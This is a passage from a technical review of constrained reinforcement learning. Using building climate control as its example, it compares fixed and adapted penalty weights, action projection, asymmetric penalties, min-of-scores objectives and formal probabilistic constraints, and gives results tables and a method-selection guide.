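| w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

This penalty applies only to the excess, so it is exact in the sense described earlier. It matches the limit once its weight exceeds the shadow price, another name for the Lagrange multiplier. Here the shadow price is the extra energy and carbon cost of removing one more unit of discomfort. It varies with the building and climate, so the weight that was best in training performed 3.9% worse than the hard limit on unseen buildings, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A weight of 100,000 was high enough everywhere, but at that weight the penalty has no advantage over the limit.

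The limit is the better choice only if the added comfort is worth the task performance given up for it. Chen and colleagues estimated the shadow price at 0.15 in the competition's units, about a quarter of the comfort weight of 0.6. When they rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.06, a penalised controller beat the hard limit by 1.8%, and at 0.006 by 28%. These results support Ramirez and colleagues' distinction between requirements and preferences and give a numerical threshold between them.

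### Projecting each action onto a permitted set

Chen and colleagues also trained policies with PPO in three ways. The first used the competition score as its reward, so its penalty weight was fixed. The second used a penalty weight that rose whenever average discomfort exceeded a limit. The third used projection, which replaces any action that would take a zone outside its band with the nearest action that a model predicts will keep it inside. For example, if the policy's action would supply too little heat, the projection raises the heat or changes the airflow just enough to keep the zone inside its band.

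The table gives total loss, then the part due to discomfort, both in thousandths. Figures up to 400,000 steps are averages of three runs, and later figures are averages of two longer runs. All were measured on four scenarios not used for training.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Adapted weight | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3, 21.9 | 93.2, 21.3 | 61.4, 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9, 5.7 | 46.6, 2.2 | 43.7, 0.10 |
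| 1,200,000 | 48.7, 10.1 | 37.8, 0.6 | 40.0, 0.12 |
| 3,000,000 | 47.1, 21.2 | 28.0, 1.6 | 57.2, 0.13 |

Projection kept buildings comfortable from the start, so training could focus on energy and carbon. With long training, the policy got worse at both. Chen and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest that the learning algorithm may be attributing the outcome to the action the policy proposed when the building received a different one.

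The agent trained with a fixed penalty never learned to keep buildings comfortable, although the penalty's weight was about four times the shadow price. At that weight, the policy with the highest reward would have kept them comfortable, but training did not find it. Chen and colleagues suspect that a single reward for the whole building made it hard to tell which zone had caused a penalty.

The adapted weight ended with the lowest loss, but it kept growing throughout training, from the competition's own weight to 61 in one run and 50 in the other. The policy's discomfort on the test scenarios was still above the limit of 0.3 in the table's units. A heavier fixed penalty might have worked as well. Training with a fixed weight of 20 or 50 would show how much of the improvement came from adapting the weight and how much from increasing it.

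All the learned policies did much worse than planning. On the competition's hidden buildings, the planner with a hard limit scored 0.0119, compared with 0.0354 for the adapted weight, 0.0499 for projection and 0.0585 for the fixed penalty. If a good model can predict each action's effects, a designer may not need reinforcement learning.

Projection also depends on such a model, and it fails if the model is wrong or no permitted action exists. When a building is cold in the morning, for instance, no setting can warm every zone within five minutes. In that case, Chen and colleagues' learner applied the policy's original action.

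### Other ways to avoid a weighted sum

A penalty can also take a different form on each side of the limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey penalize cost above the limit and give a small bonus for staying below it. If x is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is x when x is positive and α × (exp(x/α) − 1) when it is negative. With α = 0.5, being 1 unit below the limit earns a bonus of 0.43, and being 5 units below earns 0.50. The bonus therefore encourages a small margin but gives little incentive for more caution. The method still multiplies this term by a fixed weight, which has to be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier. The results also depend on α. On two running tasks, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards than 0.5 but frequent violations.

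Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, replace the sum with a minimum. For a task such as reaching a target without ever touching an obstacle, they score each episode as

min(best target score at any time, worst safety score at any time)

The target score is positive only at the target, and the safety score is positive only away from obstacles. Suppose one episode has a target score of 5 and a safety score of −1, and another has scores of 1 and 2. An equally weighted sum ranks the first episode higher, 4 to 3, although it includes a collision. Taking the minimum of the two scores ranks the second higher, 1 to −1. A positive minimum means that the agent reached the target and stayed safe, whatever units the two scores use.

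The policy needs to keep track of its best target score and worst safety score so far, because the right action can depend on whether it has already reached the target. In tests on simulated robots and an aircraft, the method came first or second in success rate on every task. The theory assumes that actions have predictable effects. In a running task with random disturbances, the method kept its lead at moderate levels, but every method did badly at the highest level. The method also suits only tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. It doesn't suit a network controller that should send as much data as possible, for example, because that task needs a return that adds up over time.

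Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, write the task and the constraint as separate formal rules about a whole run, such as "eventually reach a target" for the task and "never enter an unsafe state" for the constraint. The learner maximises the probability of satisfying the task rule, subject to a minimum probability of satisfying the constraint.

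Wagner and colleagues give an example with two actions. One is always safe and reaches the target half the time. The other leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time but is more likely to succeed overall. If the only goal is to reach the target safely, the best policy always takes the risky action. If there is also a separate requirement of 90% safety, the best policy takes the risky action a quarter of the time, which keeps the chance of reaching an unsafe state at 10% (0.25 × 40%). Wagner and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the best permitted policy as it gathers more data, but they report no experiments, and no guarantee is possible after a fixed amount of data.

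### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The property is a preference with a known exchange rate | Fixed weight | The training algorithm may distort the rate |
| Training is cheap and a rough balance is enough | Fixed weight chosen from a sweep | The weight may not suit a new task or building |
| Average cost has a clear limit, and violations during training are acceptable | Adapted weight with plain updates | Cost may overshoot or oscillate |
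| Plain updates oscillate, or the wanted outcome lies where no fixed weight can reach it | Adapted weight with PID updates | More settings to tune, especially with several limits |
| The policy should keep a small margin below its limit | Penalty that changes smoothly at the limit | The penalty must be heavy enough, and the size of the bonus needs tuning |
| A model can predict which actions comply, and violations during training are unacceptable | Projection, or planning with a hard limit | Protection is only as good as the model |
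| The agent must reach a goal and never break a rule | Minimum of two scores | Large random disturbances, and tasks where more is always better |
| The rule concerns whole runs and has a required probability | Separate formal constraint | Little practical evidence so far |
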